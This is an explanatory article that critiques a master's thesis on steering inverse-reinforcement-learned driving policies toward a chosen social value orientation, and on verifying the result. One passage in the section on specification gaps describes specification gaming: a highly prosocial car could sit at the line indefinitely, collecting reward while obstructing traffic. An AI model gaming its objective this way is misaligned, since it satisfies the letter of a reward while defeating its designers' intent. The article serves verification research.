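# Can a driving policy learned by regularized inverse reinforcement learning be verified against its intended social design?

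## What would it mean to verify that a learned driving policy matches its design?

An autonomous vehicle uses a rule, called a policy, to choose its next action from what it observes. In much current research, the policy is a neural network that engineers train on demonstrations (recordings of other drivers) instead of writing by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one family of methods for this training. The engineer looks for a reward function, a rule for scoring actions, that would explain how the recorded drivers drove, and then gives the vehicle a policy that scores well under it.

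Some drivers wave others through and some push in, so a policy learned from all of them may turn out courteous, pushy or something in between without anyone having chosen which. In his master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) proposed that the designer specify how much weight the car should give to its neighbours. An extra term in the training procedure, called a regularizer, then pulls the learned reward towards that specification. Koev also claimed that designers and regulators could then verify the result. This is a strong claim, and assessing it requires defining some terms.

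### A car at an intersection

Suppose a car comes to an intersection without traffic lights while a second car approaches on the crossing road. The first car can go, slow down or stop. The drivers have to work out between themselves who goes first. By contrast, drivers on different arms of an intersection with signals usually do not influence each other, because the light determines who passes first (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, 2022).

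Reinforcement learning describes such a scene in a few terms. The state is whatever the car observes of the situation: in the most realistic simulator that Koev uses, the position, speed and heading of up to ten vehicles, the car itself included. The actions are the choices open to the car, which in that simulator are target speeds of 0, 4.5 and 9 metres per second, with a new choice every second. The policy assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. A reward R(s, a) scores a single action a in a single state s, and the return is the total over a whole drive:

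return = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 (0.99 in the thesis) that makes later rewards count slightly less. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, given a reward specified in advance.

Suppose a toy reward gives a car 10 points for getting across and subtracts 1 point for every second it takes. (Koev uses the same two numbers in his smallest test, with the penalty applied per time step.) Ignoring the discount, a car that drives straight through in four seconds earns 10 − 4 = 6. If it first waits two seconds for the other car, it earns 4. As long as the other driver brakes in time, the best policy under this reward never waits.

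The obvious repair is to add penalties to the reward for collisions and for forcing another driver to brake, but it is hard to decide how large they should be. A car with too low a collision penalty will drive fast even when that causes crashes, while one with too high a penalty may sit at the line until the road is empty. Traffic law does not specify the right values. Wang and colleagues give the example of a lane change in congested traffic, where the law forbids a collision but leaves drivers to rely on unwritten social norms to decide how far to cooperate or compete with others to make a gap. Koev's reason for learning the reward from drivers who already follow such norms is that the norms are difficult to write into a reward.

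### Learning the reward instead of writing it

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) describes IRL as a tool for tasks whose reward function is unknown or hard to define. The textbook condition is that, under the inferred reward, no policy has a higher expected return than the demonstrator's. This condition is far too weak, because infinitely many rewards meet it, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good.

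Researchers therefore add an assumption about how people choose. In maximum entropy IRL, a standard version, drivers favor better courses of action but do not always take the best one. The probability of a course is proportional to the exponential of its return. Under the toy reward, going first returns 6 and waiting returns 4, so drivers would go first e⁶⁻⁴ = e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as they would wait. If the recordings show drivers waiting half the time, the toy reward is wrong. The fitted reward must give both courses the same return, so waiting must earn 2 more points from somewhere.

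A driver who slows for another car at an intersection may do so out of consideration for the other driver, fear of a crash, or a dislike of entering intersections at speed. All of these explanations fit the recordings, but they imply different behavior once the situation changes, for instance when the other car has already stopped and the danger has passed.

Recordings in which drivers wait half the time could come from a population in which every driver wavers, or from one in which half the drivers always wait and the other half never do. A reward that makes waiting and going equally good does not describe any driver in the second population. Standard IRL assumes that all the demonstrations share one goal. Mone and colleagues instead sort the recordings into clusters of similar behaviour and then learn a separate reward for each cluster. Koev, whose thesis two of them supervised, objects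 that methods with several rewards give the designer no way to dictate which reward should govern the car. He keeps all the recordings together and has the designer choose the policy's social character in advance.

Companies have also used IRL outside university simulators. *DriveIRL* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2023) presents what it calls the first published planner to drive a car in dense urban traffic using IRL, trained on more than 500 hours of expert driving. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 miles of autonomous driving around Las Vegas with another planner from the same company, Motional. In that planner, a separate search first finds safe candidate paths, and the learned reward only picks the most human-like among them. Another self-driving company, Aurora, counts IRL among the methods spreading through the field in its post *AI transparency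 the why and how*, and says it has long discussed using the general approach on the road. These are the companies' own accounts, but they show that a learned reward can help steer a real car, so it is reasonable to want a way to check one.

### Weighing one's own progress against other people's

Social value orientation, or SVO, is a concept from social psychology. It describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and somebody else, and psychologists can express it as an angle on a ring. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, built the angle into a model of driving. For two drivers, the first driver's utility is

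utility = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other's reward)

At φ = 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° they are prosocial and count both rewards equally. At 90° they are altruistic and count only the other's. The angle can also be negative, as with a competitive driver at −45°, who tries to maximize how much their reward exceeds the other's.

The toy reward shows how the angle φ changes a driver's choice. If the first car goes, it earns 6. The other car has to stop and start again, takes eight seconds, and earns 2. If the first car waits two seconds, it earns 4, while the other drives through in four seconds and earns 6. Going is therefore worth 6 cos φ + 2 sin φ, and waiting is worth 4 cos φ + 6 sin φ. Waiting is worth more when tan φ exceeds ½, which holds for angles between about 27° and 90°. The egoist therefore goes and the prosocial driver waits, although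 both face the same rewards.

Schwarting and colleagues use the angle in two ways. The first is to predict what other drivers will do. In their example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, the autonomous car watches the oncoming driver, computes the path that each candidate angle would produce, and estimates the driver's angle as the one whose path best fits the observed motion. An egoistic driver will not yield, so the car waits. The second use is to give the car its own angle, which a user might set or which might change with the situation. They suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable.

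The evidence suggests that the angle helps predict how people merge, but it doesn't show that an angle is a good way to prescribe how a car should behave. On 92 merges by human drivers on a US highway, the model with estimated angles had an error about 25% lower than a baseline that treated each driver in isolation. Most of that gain seems to come from the angle, because the same model with purely egoistic drivers lowered the error by only about 5%.

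Koev uses the SVO angle to prescribe behaviour, and he changes what it weighs. His individual reward measures the car's own progress. His social reward measures the car's effect on its neighbours, whereas the older definition counts the rewards those neighbours receive. Koev's social reward is positive when the car slows to let others through, negative when the car forces them to brake, and zero when the car is nowhere near them. Under the older definition, a car that stays out of the way gets credit for progress its neighbours would have made anyway. Because of this change, Koev calls his method "SVO inspired", and results about SVO in people do not automatically carry over to it.

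### What the thesis claims

According to Koev's summary, the method lets designers and regulators "verify that an autonomous vehicle's social behaviour actively matches its intended design". The argument is that if a car's social behaviour is an accident of its training data, the car is difficult to certify, and it is even harder to hold anyone accountable for what it does. If the designer has to choose an angle, that choice is a documented commitment that an auditor can check.

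A simple check is to run the policy many times, average its individual and social rewards separately, and compute the angle that the two averages form. The designer then compares this angle with the target. If the target was 45° and the measured angle is close to 45°, the training worked as intended.

The claim comes from Koev's master's thesis, with which he graduated on 28 May 2026, and he does not seem to have published a later paper on the method. A master's thesis has to satisfy an examining committee, which is less demanding than review by independent specialists. The paper by Mone and colleagues came out three months before he graduated and concerns their clustering method, so it does not test his. Koev ran all his experiments in simulation, with demonstrations from artificial drivers whose preferences he had set himself. He identifies this as the biggest limitation of the work.

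The wording also poses a problem that better experiments would not remove. The summary describes a match with the "intended design", while the introduction describes a match with the vehicle's "stated intent". Designers may state something different from what they intend, so checking a policy against their statement may not show whether it matches their intent.

### Four things that could match or fail to match

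Writers on AI safety have drawn this kind of distinction for some time. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, separates the task a designer wants a system to perform, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. DeepMind researchers use the labels ideal, design and revealed specification for much the same levels, as Analytics India Magazine reports. With IRL there is one more item to keep track of, because the reward that comes out of training need not be the one the designer wrote. That makes four:

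1. The intended design is what the designer wants the car to do. At the intersection this might be to let others go first when it costs little, without holding up traffic or endangering anyone.
2. The declared target is what the designer writes down: the definitions of the individual and the social reward, and the target angle.
3. The learned reward is the reward function that training produces.
4. Behaviour on the road is what the car does among real road users.

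The specification gap is the difference between the intended design and the declared target. Koev acknowledges that his social reward covers only vehicles, leaving out pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. If a pedestrian steps up to the kerb and no other car is in sight, the social reward is zero, so any target angle below 90° favours driving on, which no designer would want.

The specification can also fail in the opposite direction. The social reward rewards the car for low speed whenever other cars are close to the intersection. At a high enough angle, a car that stops at the line and never moves again can keep collecting reward for as long as cross-traffic keeps coming. It then obstructs traffic, although the designer wanted it to be courteous. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without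 achieving the outcome its author intended.

The learning gap is the difference between the declared target and the learned reward. Suppose the target angle is 45° and the declared target scores waiting above going when the other car is ten metres away. Training pulls the learned reward towards this ranking but also towards the demonstrations, and in Koev's data a third of those come from egoistic drivers. If the pull towards the target is too weak, the learned reward may still score going above waiting.

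Even if the learned reward favours waiting, the car may still go. The behaviour gap is this difference between what the learned reward favours and what the car does on the road. A parked van may hide the other car from the sensors, or the neural network may misjudge an arrangement of vehicles that was rare in training. The policy may also have learned to pull out because the simulated drivers braked, while the real driver does not.

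Comparing the two angles checks behaviour, so far only in a simulator, against the declared target. The comparison covers the learning gap and part of the behaviour gap together, so a mismatch does not by itself show where the fault lies. Even if the angles agree, two faults may have cancelled out, such as a learned reward that makes the driving too pushy and a network that makes it too hesitant.

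Comparing the target angle with the measured angle cannot reveal the specification gap, because both angles depend on the same two hand-written rewards. Anything those rewards leave out is missing from both angles. A car could ignore pedestrians, for example, without changing its measured angle.

Engineers distinguish between verifying a system, which means checking that it meets its specification, and validating it, which means checking that the specification is the right one. If the declared target is the specification, then Koev's procedure is an attempt at verification, and "stated intent" correctly describes what the policy is checked against. "Intended design" implies validation as well. The car that scores exactly 45° but drives on past the waiting pedestrian has passed verification and failed validation, and repeating the same test would not reveal the failure.

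Validation includes asking which angle a car ought to have. Koev does not try to answer this question. He regards the required degree of prosociality as a political decision, since it affects people on the road who have no say in it.

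## How does a regularizer put a social target into a learned policy?

The demonstrations in Koev's most realistic simulator come from three artificial drivers. He trained each one by ordinary reinforcement learning, for five million time steps, on a reward that weighed the car's own progress against its effect on neighbouring vehicles. The angle that set this balance was 0° for the egoistic driver, 45° for the prosocial one and 90° for the altruistic one. He then recorded their driving and pooled equal amounts from each.

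### One reward for three kinds of driver

Suppose that when another car is close to the intersection, the egoistic driver goes and the other two stop. The recordings then contain two stops for every go. A maximum entropy model reproduces this ratio if stopping is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than going, counting everything that follows. The resulting policy stops two thirds of the time.

None of the three drivers behaves like this. The policy makes a new choice every second, so if the other car is still close, it has about a 70% chance of pulling out within three seconds. If the program always takes the most probable action, the car always stops, and the egoistic third of the data has no effect on what it does. The ratio also depends on how long drivers take. A driver who waits at the line for ten seconds adds ten decisions to stop to the data, while one who drives straight through adds only one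 or two decisions to go. An equal mix of the three drivers can therefore still produce a dataset in which most decisions at the line are stops.

Nobody chose the resulting driving style, which depends on who happened to be in the dataset and on details of the program. Koev describes the learned reward as settling on one style or swinging between several. In his larger gridworld (a simulated road made of cells), the policy he trained without a regularizer stopped before the intersection and never crossed.

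### How IQ-Learn gets a reward and a policy from one function

Maximum entropy IRL searches for a reward under which the demonstrations score well and other policies score badly. Done naively, this requires two nested loops: the outer loop proposes a reward, and the inner loop solves a whole reinforcement learning problem to find the best policy for it. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the inner loop. Their method learns a single function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s, with a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. Everything else follows from Q:

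policy: π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

soft value: V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

implicit reward: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Here s′ is the next state, the sums run over all available actions b, and τ is a temperature (1 in the thesis) that sets how random the policy is. The soft value is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value in the state. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the formula for r subtracts that discounted value from Q to recover the reward. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, Q-functions and rewards correspond one-to-one.

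Suppose a car at the line has Q-values of 3 for stopping, 2 for driving slowly and 2 for driving fast. The soft value is 3.55 and the policy stops 58% of the time. If stopping leads to a state with a soft value of 2.5, the implicit reward for stopping is 3 − 0.99 × 2.5 ≈ 0.53.

Training adjusts Q to make a loss as small as possible. Koev uses the version based on the χ² divergence, a measure of how far the learner's behaviour is from the demonstrators'. With his setting of 0.5 for its parameter, and with the first term weighted as Garg and colleagues weight it, the loss is

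L_IQ = −E_demo[r] + E[V(s) − γV(s′)] + ½ E_demo[r²]

where E_demo is an average over the demonstrated transitions. The first term raises the reward of what the demonstrators did. The middle one, the value term, lowers what the learner could collect by following its own policy, because the average of V(s) − γV(s′) is proportional to the expected soft value at the start of a drive. The last is a penalty on large rewards, which restrains the growth of the first.

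In this loss, the reward term and the penalty combine into −r + ½r² = ½(r − 1)² − ½, which is smallest at r = 1. In Koev's setting, leaving the value term aside, the loss therefore pulls the reward towards 1 for both the egoistic driver's dash and the altruistic driver's stop. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a variant that also penalizes large rewards on the learner's own transitions. Training that variant amounts to assigning one fixed reward to everything the demonstrators did and another to everything the learner does. Garg and colleagues remark that averaging the penalty over the demonstrations lets it accommodate several modes of behaviour. This helps the method reproduce a mixture, but does not make it favour one part of the mixture over another.

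Koev also says that the penalty keeps the learned reward within bounds. This claim seems too strong, because the loss he prints applies the penalty only to demonstrated transitions. Al-Hafez and colleagues obtain their bound by penalizing the learner's transitions as well. Without that, the reward that optimizes the loss can be arbitrarily negative for an action that the learner takes often and the demonstrators hardly ever take.

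### The two hand-written rewards

To break the tie between driving styles, Koev scores every demonstrated transition with two rewards of his own. In the intersection simulator the individual reward is

r_env = (2.0 × progress + 0.5 × speed) × on_road − 0.15

Progress is the scaled distance gained along the route, speed is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and on_road is 1 on the road and 0 off it. A collision replaces the reward for that step with −2.0, arrival replaces it with +1.0, and running out of time subtracts another 0.5. A crash is therefore penalized about as much as standing still for thirteen seconds, not counting the progress the car loses because its drive ends.

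The social reward applies only inside an influence zone, where the car is in a position to affect others. In the simulator, this zone covers the last part of the approach lane and the lanes through the intersection, and cross-traffic counts when it is within 20 metres. Inside the zone,

r_social = 0.2 × (1 − v/v_max) × n − (sum of disruptions)

where v is the car's speed and n is the number of neighbours nearby. The first part is the yielding bonus, which is largest when the car stands still and grows with the number of neighbours who benefit. The second part is the disruption penalty. If a neighbour loses more than 1 metre per second between one time step and the next, the penalty is the loss divided by 5, up to a maximum of 1. Smaller losses count as ordinary fluctuation. A neighbour collision that the car causes costs a further 5.

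Koev calls this signal "counterfactually inspired", but the formula does not compare the neighbour's speed with what it would have been had the car not been there. It uses the speed loss whatever its cause, so a neighbour's braking for a third vehicle counts against the car.

The formula in the thesis also doesn't match its explanation. The printed version takes the larger of the neighbour's speed loss and the 1 metre per second threshold, and divides it by 5. A neighbour who doesn't slow down at all would still reduce the reward by 0.2, the same amount the car gains for that neighbour by stopping completely. If both parts count the same neighbours, the printed social reward can never be positive. Koev reports positive averages for his cooperative drivers, so his program presumably follows the explanation. The reward definitions are part of the declared target, so an auditor who used the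 printed formula would check the policy against the wrong target.

The score combines the two rewards at the target angle:

R_total = cos α × r_env + sin α × r_social

A car at the line can stop or go at full speed as a single neighbour approaches. If the car stops and the neighbour drives on, r_env is −0.15 and r_social is +0.2. If the car goes, and we assume its progress is 0.2, r_env is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.75. We also assume that the neighbour then brakes hard, losing 5 metres per second, so r_social is −1. At 0°, going scores 0.75 and stopping scores −0.15. At 45°, going scores −0.18 and stopping scores 0.04. The preference changes from going to stopping at about 37°.

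### Adding the score to the loss

IRL is an ill-posed problem, since many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A standard remedy for such problems is Tikhonov regularization, which adds a squared penalty for straying from a prior guess:

L = L_data(θ) + λ‖θ − θ_prior‖²

Here θ is whatever the method has to estimate, and λ sets the weight of the guess relative to the data. With a guess of zero, the penalty only keeps the solution small, as IQ-Learn's penalty on r² does. It cannot favour one driving style over another, but it can still be useful. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a theoretical paper on imitation learning, derives an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, using the curvature that a regularizer gives the reward problem.

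Koev's idea is to use the social score as the guess. He adds

L_reg = E_demo[(r − λR_total)²]

to L_IQ and minimizes the sum. He prefers a squared penalty to one on the absolute difference, because the latter would make the learned reward match the score exactly on most transitions and depart sharply from it on the rest. He wants a soft preference everywhere.

In the example, with λ = 1 and a target of 45°, stopping has an implicit reward of 0.53 and a score of 0.04. The added loss is (0.53 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.24, and it pulls the reward for stopping down.

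In his experiments, however, Koev replaces r_env and r_social in the per-step score with cumulative discounted returns, G_env and G_social, which he stores with each transition. If the driver who stopped went on to collect an individual return of 3 and a social return of 1, the score becomes 0.71 × (3 + 1) ≈ 2.8. The added loss is now about 5.3, and it pushes up the reward for the same stop.

### What the returns change

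Koev defends the use of returns. He argues that Q-values are totals over a drive, so an r computed from them has the same scale, and a target made of totals needs no separate rescaling.

This argument is weak because the subtraction in r = Q − γV(s′) removes the value of future steps. If every step gave a reward of 1 forever and γ were 0.99, Q would be 100 but r would still be 1, ignoring the bonus for varied actions. Errors in Q and V can make r much larger early in training, but once r settles, it has the scale of a single step's reward.

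A reward that did match the returns would also overweight late events. If each stored return covers the drive from its transition onwards, as returns usually do, a penalty in the fifteenth second appears in the targets of all fifteen transitions up to that point, while a penalty in the first second appears in only one. With the usual discounting, the late penalty counts about 14 times as much in total as the early one.

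Koev's second defence is better. He says the added loss only favours some of the rewards that explain the data over others, without implying that R_total is the true reward. This is coherent, but it makes the result harder to check, because an auditor who compares the learned reward with the declared per-step score, action by action, may find a mismatch even when training has worked exactly as designed.

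The returns do show which drivers each target favours. Koev reports the average returns per drive for his three demonstrators, and the scores follow by arithmetic:

| Demonstrator | Individual return | Social return | Score at 0° | Score at 45° | Score at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 7.13 | −2.00 | 7.13 | 3.63 | −2.00 |
| Prosocial | 4.88 | 0.68 | 4.88 | 3.93 | 0.68 |
| Altruistic | 0.01 | 1.76 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 1.76 |

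Each target gives its own kind of driver the highest score. But at 45° the prosocial driver scores only 0.3 higher than the egoistic one, and below about 40° the egoistic driver scores higher. A prosocial target therefore steers the policy strongly away from the altruistic demonstrations but only slightly away from the egoistic ones.

Individual drives also vary widely around these averages. Koev abandoned the standard social reward, which counts what the neighbours receive, because it hardly distinguished his prosocial drivers from his altruistic ones (12.16 against 12.24 per drive). His replacement puts all three drivers in the right order, but the gap between prosocial and altruistic drivers is still only 0.17 standard deviations, which is negligible on his own scale. If the returns are roughly bell-shaped, a random altruistic drive has a higher social return than a random prosocial one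 about 55% of the time. The replacement also narrowed the gap between egoistic and prosocial drivers from 1.17 standard deviations to 0.46.

Averages can keep the same order even when many individual drives point the other way, and here nearly half of the comparisons between prosocial and altruistic drives would. So the fixed order that Koev cites in reply doesn't show that every drive moves the reward in the same direction.

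### What λ does

Koev calls λ the regularization strength and says that setting it to zero recovers standard IQ-Learn. In the Tikhonov formula he starts from, this would be right, because λ multiplies the whole penalty. In his own loss λ multiplies only the target inside the bracket. Expanding the square makes the difference visible:

(r − λR_total)² = r² − 2λR_total r + λ²R_total²

The r² term isn't multiplied by λ, so setting λ = 0 removes the social target but leaves an extra penalty on r². Together with the ½r² already in IQ-Learn, this makes 1.5r², three times the original penalty. A program could skip the added loss when λ is zero, which would make the baseline standard IQ-Learn. But changing λ from zero would then both introduce the social target and increase the penalty.

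The two squared terms also compromise on where the reward should lie. Between them, ½r² and (r − λR_total)² are smallest at r = ⅔λR_total, so even without any other influence the reward would reach only about 0.67 of the stated target. Including IQ-Learn's reward term, and still leaving the value term aside, the preferred reward on a demonstrated transition is

r = (1 + 2λR_total)/3

which is ⅓ at λ = 0, where standard IQ-Learn has 1. With λ = 1 and a target of 0°, putting in the average returns from the table gives preferred rewards of about 5.1 for the egoistic driver, 3.6 for the prosocial one and 0.3 for the altruistic one. This is how the regularizer breaks the tie. At 45° the values are 3.0 for the prosocial driver and 2.8 for the egoistic one, so the tie is only just broken.

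Raising λ gives the social target more influence, since 2λR_total grows while the 1 from the demonstrations stays fixed. But it does so by increasing the learned reward, which keeps growing with λ. In the ordinary Tikhonov formula, a very large λ would instead make the learned reward equal to the score. Larger rewards produce larger differences between Q-values, which make the policy less random at a fixed temperature. So λ changes how random the policy is as well as how social it is, which may partly explain the abrupt change in behaviour that Koev found when he varied λ.

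Separating the two roles would be easy. *RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) also penalizes the squared distance between the implicit reward and a non-zero target, but it gives the penalty a separate weight. Its targets are two numbers adjusted during training, one for the demonstrations and one for the learner, and they have no social content. A designer could keep the separate weight and use the social score as the target. The documentation would then need to state both numbers, since an angle alone would not determine the training objective.

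### The two designs Koev rejected

Koev considered two other places to insert the score. One, the Bellman target shift, replaces r in IQ-Learn's reward term with r − λR_total, so that a demonstrated transition needs a learned reward greater than its weighted social score to count in its favour. He objects that λ would need careful tuning because the scale of the Q-values changes. He also objects that the penalty on r² would no longer limit the learned reward if it used the shifted reward, and would make the loss inconsistent if it used the original one.

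A simpler objection applies to the χ² version, where the reward term is just −E_demo[r]. Subtracting λR_total from r in that term adds a quantity to the loss that does not depend on Q, so it changes the loss's value but does not affect training.

Shifting only the penalty would work better. Replacing ½r² with ½(r − λR_total)² makes the preferred reward 1 + λR_total, and setting λ = 0 gives back standard IQ-Learn exactly. Koev at one point describes his contribution as moving the centre of IQ-Learn's existing penalty, but the loss he trains with keeps the old penalty and adds a second.

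The other rejected design, demonstration reweighting, leaves the loss unchanged. It samples each transition with probability proportional to exp(R_total/τ_w), so the learner sees high-scoring transitions more often. A lower temperature τ_w favors high scores more strongly. With the average scores at 45°, a temperature of 1 would give the prosocial driver about 55% of the sample and the egoistic driver 41%. At 0.1, the prosocial driver would get about 95% and the other two would share the rest.

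Koev objects that strict reweighting wastes data. An egoistic driver may change lanes skilfully, and a learner that never sees those lane changes cannot learn the skill. He argues that with his regularizer, the policy learns physical competence from all drivers and takes only its social character from the score.

But the two losses act on the same reward value. At a target of 90° and λ = 1, the average egoistic drive has a preferred reward of −1, so the skilful lane change gets a low reward along with the rudeness. The demonstrations include the manoeuvre, but the regularizer trains the learner to avoid it. Nothing in the formula separates skill from manners, and experiments are needed to test whether a policy can learn one without the other in practice.

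### Setting a social target without this regularizer

A designer who has written both rewards could skip the demonstrations and train a policy on R_total. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) do this in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, for simulated cars that merge onto and leave a highway. Their reward has the same cosine and sine weights, but its social part is the other vehicles' reward, as in the older definition. They hold that neither extreme of the angle is best, and add a separate component that blocks high-risk actions regardless of the reward.

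This route is attractive for verification because the policy is trained on the declared target itself, so there is no learned reward that could differ from it. The remaining questions are whether training found a good policy for that reward and whether the reward was the right one.

Koev made his demonstrators the same way, so the expert at 45° is already a policy trained on the score that the regularizer later reintroduces. Learning from demonstrations generally makes sense because human drivers know things that no one has written into r_env, such as how much room to leave a hesitant driver. But demonstrators trained only on the two hand-written rewards have no such knowledge to pass on, so these experiments cannot show that the extra step of IRL is worthwhile.

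The other route is to separate different kinds of driver with CoMI-IRL, a clustering method by Mone and colleagues. It trains a neural network to place similar recordings close together, and the designer doesn't have to specify the number of groups in advance. They tested it on five simulated robot tasks. On one of these, a competing method had only three categories for six kinds of behaviour, and it mixed the leftover recordings into those three. Fitting one reward to three kinds of driver is a more extreme case of the same problem.

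Koev objects that the designer cannot choose among the resulting rewards, but this seems fixable. The designer could measure each group's average individual and social returns, compute the group's angle from them, and learn a policy from the group whose angle is closest to the target. That policy would stay close to how some real drivers behave.

The harder problem is that the groups may have nothing to do with courtesy. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, CoMI-IRL found twelve groups where the experimenters had built in six, because it also separated movements by which way the elbow bent. Recordings of traffic could likewise split by lane or by speed. If no group drives at anything like 45°, the designer cannot get a 45° car from the groups, whereas the regularizer at least allows the designer to ask for one.

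## How closely did the trained policies match their targets?

A policy trained with a 45° target may not end up at 45°. Koev tested his regularizer in three simulated environments: a 5×5 grid, a 7×7 grid, and an intersection in the public driving simulator Highway-Env. In each, he pooled equal shares of recordings from an egoistic, a prosocial and an altruistic driver. He then trained a baseline policy on the pool without the regularizer and three policies with it, using targets of 0°, 45° and 90°.

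### The smallest test

In the 5×5 grid, the car and one other vehicle head for the same cell, and each would reach it on its second move. The car can wait or advance one cell. The other vehicle always advances, unless that would put both in the shared cell at once. There are so few possible states that Koev could compute the best policy for each angle exactly, using value iteration, which recalculates the value of every state until the values stop changing.

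With a target of 0°, the learned policy drives straight through and the other vehicle has to hold back. At 45° it waits one step, lets the other vehicle pass, and goes. At 90° both the learned policy and the baseline wait four steps. One step is enough to let the other vehicle through without delay, so the last three help nobody, but the score doesn't penalize them because at 90° it gives no weight to the car's own lost time.

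The difference between the 0° and 45° policies is good evidence that the target matters, since both come from the same recordings and the baseline behaves like neither. But this is evidence about the added loss, not the social reward Koev proposes, because this grid uses an older definition of social reward, which gives 10 points when the other vehicle arrives and subtracts 1 per step. He drops that definition in the two larger environments.

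### The two larger environments

In the 7×7 grid, the car crosses from west to east while other vehicles, which have right of way, drive north. It can stop, move one cell or move two cells per step. One vehicle always comes from the south, and a second may appear at any step with probability 0.3. The car has 7 positions and 3 speeds, and each of the other two vehicles has 8 positions (counting "not there yet") and 3 speeds, which makes 7 × 3 × 24² = 12,096 states. Koev could solve this exactly, but he instead solved a version without randomness and then recorded the resulting drivers in the random version. These demonstrators are therefore optimal for a slightly easier problem than the one they face.

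At the Highway-Env intersection, the policy receives 70 numbers, seven for each of up to ten vehicles. Each drive starts with five vehicles, more can appear at every step, and the drive lasts at most 20 seconds. The simulator steers, so the policy only chooses among the three target speeds. An exact solution is not feasible here. Koev trained the demonstrators with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and they may fall well short of the best policy for their angles.

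He averages the results over five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run. He calls them evaluation seeds and says they account for randomness in the traffic. This suggests that the reported spread measures how much one trained policy's results vary with the traffic, not how much they would change if he retrained the policy. He doesn't report how many drives each seed covers or which λ he used for the policies in the tables below.

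### Target and measured angles

| Environment | Target angle | Measured angle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 grid | 0° | −42° | 42° |
| 7×7 grid | 45° | 39° | 6° |
| 7×7 grid | 90° | 152° | 62° |
| Intersection | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Intersection | 45° | 30° | 15° |
| Intersection | 90° | 131° | 41° |

Three of the six policies come within 20° of their target, the tolerance that Koev uses elsewhere in his thesis. Even the best possible policy for a target can have a different measured angle, so a larger difference doesn't necessarily mean that training failed. Looking at how each policy behaves, and how the baseline behaves without any target, can therefore help in interpreting the differences.

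The 90° policy in the 7×7 grid stops before the intersection and never crosses. The baseline does the same, and both measure 152°. A regularizer with no effect would have produced the same result, so this test cannot show that the regularizer did anything. A better test would use recordings from which the baseline learns to drive through, perhaps with a large majority of egoistic drivers, and check whether a 90° target then makes the car stop. Koev nevertheless concludes that across all his environments the regularizer "successfully manages to align the recovered reward with the target social profile".

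The other two grid policies are much better evidence. With a target of 0°, the car crosses at full speed whatever the traffic, whereas the baseline trained on the same data never crosses. With a target of 45°, the car stops when another vehicle is one cell away and sometimes crosses when the nearest one is three or more cells away. Neither the baseline nor the two extreme policies drive like this.

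At the intersection, the 0° policy matches its target exactly and the 45° policy comes fairly close. The altruistic policy measures 131°, which is 41° above its 90° target. Koev calls this "a bit off", but the error is almost as large as the 45° between his prosocial and altruistic targets. An angle above 90° also means that the car's average individual reward was negative.

### Arriving, waiting and crashing

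The angle doesn't measure whether the car reaches its destination, so Koev also reports how the drives at the intersection ended. In the table below, a learner is a policy trained with the regularizer on the mixed recordings, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

| Policy | Collision | Arrival | Timeout | Speed (km/h) | Time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic demonstrator | 29 ± 5.4% | 70 ± 5.3% | 1 ± 0.4% | 28 | 2% |
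| Egoistic learner (0°) | 29 ± 4.0% | 55 ± 3.3% | 16 ± 2.3% | 20 | 21% |
| Prosocial demonstrator | 25 ± 1.5% | 54 ± 2.7% | 21 ± 3.9% | 16 | 33% |
| Prosocial learner (45°) | 23 ± 2.5% | 46 ± 1.7% | 32 ± 1.7% | 16 | 33% |
| Altruistic demonstrator | 29 ± 3.1% | 0 ± 0.0% | 71 ± 3.1% | 5.8 | 62% |
| Altruistic learner (90°) | 11 ± 1.7% | 1 ± 1.2% | 88 ± 1.9% | 3.8 | 71% |
| Baseline, no regularizer | 18 ± 2.6% | 23.6 ± 1.4% | 58.4 ± 2.0% | 10.2 | 51.5% |

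This table contains the strongest evidence that the regularizer can steer a policy. The three learners had the same recordings, yet two drive faster than the baseline and arrive more often, while the third hardly moves. The gaps in speed and arrival rate are far larger than the spread across seeds. The 90° target had a clear effect here, unlike in the grid.

A learner can match its target angle and still drive differently from its demonstrator. The egoistic learner matches its target angle exactly but spends ten times as much of its time stopped as its demonstrator does. The prosocial learner misses its target angle by 15° but has the same average speed as its demonstrator and is stopped for the same share of the time.

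Koev reads the learners' results as a steady trade-off between social alignment and driving competence. As the target rises from 0° to 45° to 90°, collisions fall from 29% to 23% to 11%, and arrivals fall from 55% to 46% to 1%. He considers 45° the most practical setting because its collision rate is six percentage points lower than at 0°, though its arrival rate is also nine points lower. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, likewise found that the best setting for merging onto a highway lies between selfish and selfless.

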